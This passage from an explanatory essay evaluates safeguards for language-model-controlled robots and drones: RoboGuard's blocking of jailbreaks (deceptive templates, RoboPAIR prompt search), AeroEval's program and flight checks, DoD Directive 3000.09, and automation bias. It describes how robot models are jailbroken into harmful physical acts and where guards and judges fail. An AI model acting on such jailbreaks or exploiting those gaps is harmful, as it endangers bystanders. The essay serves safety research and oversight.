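They tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that make a robot's model ignore its safety training. Each attack had 210 trials in simulated surroundings:

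| Attack | Successful attacks without RoboGuard | Successful attacks with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | No comparison | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a physical robot, it reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests. That is a strong result, although 35 independent trials without a success would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%.

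The remaining failures in simulation occurred when the language model left out a formula or wrote an unsuitable one, so they did not contradict the theorem. Some tests, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate comparison in office environments, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas and in 12.8% when it did not.

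In one physical test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard created a formula that kept the robot from approaching that person. A check before the run could have included a general rule about people but could not have named the region to avoid.

This protection fails if the robot does not detect the person. Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would lead to unsafe behaviour. In the simulated trials, the researchers generated the maps themselves, so the 2.3% is weak evidence about errors in perception.

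### Checking the program and the flight

Astu and colleagues directly compared examining a program with observing what it does, using AeroEval, their system that checks drone programs and then simulates their flights. They tested five types of mission: delivery to several destinations, a farm survey, cable inspection, radio-tower inspection, and search and track. Each arrangement had ten runs per mission type, with one initial program and up to three repairs.

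| Checks used | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 44% | 31–58% |
| Simulated flight only | 56% | 42–69% |
| Both | 88% | 76–94% |

With program checks alone, 22 of 50 runs (44%) succeeded. The 28 failures came from three mission types. Eight delivery drones flew into a building, all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field, and all ten tower inspections were flown at the wrong height or left gaps between search lanes.

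When only the flight was checked, four of the ten search-and-track runs contained invalid calls to the drone's functions, which a check of the program's text can find immediately. A failed flight alone also does not show whether the planner model used a function wrongly or misunderstood the mission, so the model has less information for repairing the program.

The 44% is not an upper limit for formal verification, because AeroEval's program checks are not proofs. A precise rule could have required the survey to start from the right edge, and a solver with a correct map could have caught the route through the building. But the solver's proof would not cover a crane that arrived after someone drew the map.

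There is also reason to doubt the size of the combined gain. Astu and colleagues report the same 88% for their main experiment, which allowed up to 15 attempts per run and needed an average of six for delivery missions and 12.8 for tower inspections. An equally good result seems unlikely with a limit of four attempts. The qualitative finding is more secure, since the program checks and the flight checks clearly caught different errors.

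"Success" here means that AeroEval's own checks accepted the program, apart from additional errors the researchers identified in the partial arrangements. The flight judge sometimes accepts bad flights, so some of the 88% may be failures. In the main tests, the same language model wrote and judged the programs, and it may have made the same mistake in both roles. Judges in other systems are also unreliable. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that use vision-language models to recognise failed robot tasks, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

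Three accepted programs also ran on a small physical drone, once each, and all three missions succeeded. An expert reviewed every program first, and the flights took place over an open field with a radius of about 50 metres. The flights show that a program can work outside the simulator but provide little evidence about flying near buildings. Astu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, and they say AeroEval's acceptance of a program applies only to the mission and environment it has evaluated.

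### Directive 3000.09

A program can work correctly while the weapon it controls is still unacceptable, and military organisations already have rules for this. In the United States, the main one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

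The January 2023 version still appears to be current, although the deadline for updating it was 3 September 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The directive concerns weapons, so it could apply to a program that directs an armed drone but probably not to one that disconnects a headquarters' own computers. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that passes a target from a sensor to a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat that whole chain as a weapon system, which would bring more control programs under the directive.

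The directive requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what "appropriate" means. A checker cannot supply the missing standard. It can prove that the program never orders a strike without first getting an officer's approval, but that proof covers only a small part of the requirement if a headquarters decides that the officer must also have enough time and information to disagree.

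An officer who approves a strike because the plan was verified is still responsible for the choice of target. According to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, people who authorise or operate weapons with autonomous functions must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that places responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools on the human operator and the chain of command, not on the software.

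Under the testing requirement, the weapon system must have demonstrated suitable performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, which a plan written seconds ago has not done. The plan's proof covers every run that the assumptions allow. A test covers only a few runs, but it includes the real radios, firewalls and sensors, so tests can support the contracts on which the proof depends. For example, if `isolate_host` has cut off the right machine in hundreds of trials on the headquarters' equipment, the officer has more reason to trust a proof that uses its contract.

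Assessors could also test the planner model and the checker together on a large sample of requests. If the checker accepted no harmful plans in 300 independent trials, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures was below 1%, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. That bound would apply only to requests like those in the sample. An attacker will look for unusual requests, so the sample would have to include deliberately deceptive ones.

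A passed check is therefore a poor substitute for testing. In June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision of the directive could shorten testing and limit human judgement. A checker might make such cuts look safer than they are, because the proof would be equally valid whether or not anyone had tested the tools.

### The value of a "verified" label

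Engineers can reply that a partial guarantee can still remove a whole class of failure. The tests of TACIT and CaMeLoT support this, since no wrapped secret leaked and no unsafe plan for the security operations centre passed. An officer who no longer has to check for a missing approval or an open ticket has more time to judge whether the alert is genuine.

The benefit depends on whether the officer uses the time that way. The word "verified" could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The officer may think the action itself was verified, although the checker examined only the plan.

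In AeroEval's main experiment, the planner model wrote 293 programs. The program checks stopped 142 and let through 103 that later failed. If all the rejections were justified, 42% of the bad programs passed. A reviewer working alone who missed half of all bad programs would do worse than these checks. But if a reviewer who missed only a fifth stopped reviewing because of the label, the share that got through would rise from 20% to 42%. Using both the checks and an equally careful review could reduce that share to about 8%, assuming that the reviewer found the remaining errors as easily as the others.

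That assumption is optimistic, since errors that survive a check are often the less obvious ones. No experiment seems to have measured how a "verified" label changes officers' decisions about control programs either, and the available warnings are indirect. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where the concern was speed. Ramos's experience suggests how persuasive several agreeing reports can be, even when the leader is trained and no software is involved. He concludes that a system that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision.

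A more precise label would at least avoid claiming too much. For the network-defence program, the screen could show that the plan isolates at most three hosts and asks before isolating anything listed as a server. It could also show that the inventory is six days old and that nobody has confirmed the alert about `ws-14`. The officer could then phone the person who uses `ws-14` before the plan isolates that workstation.
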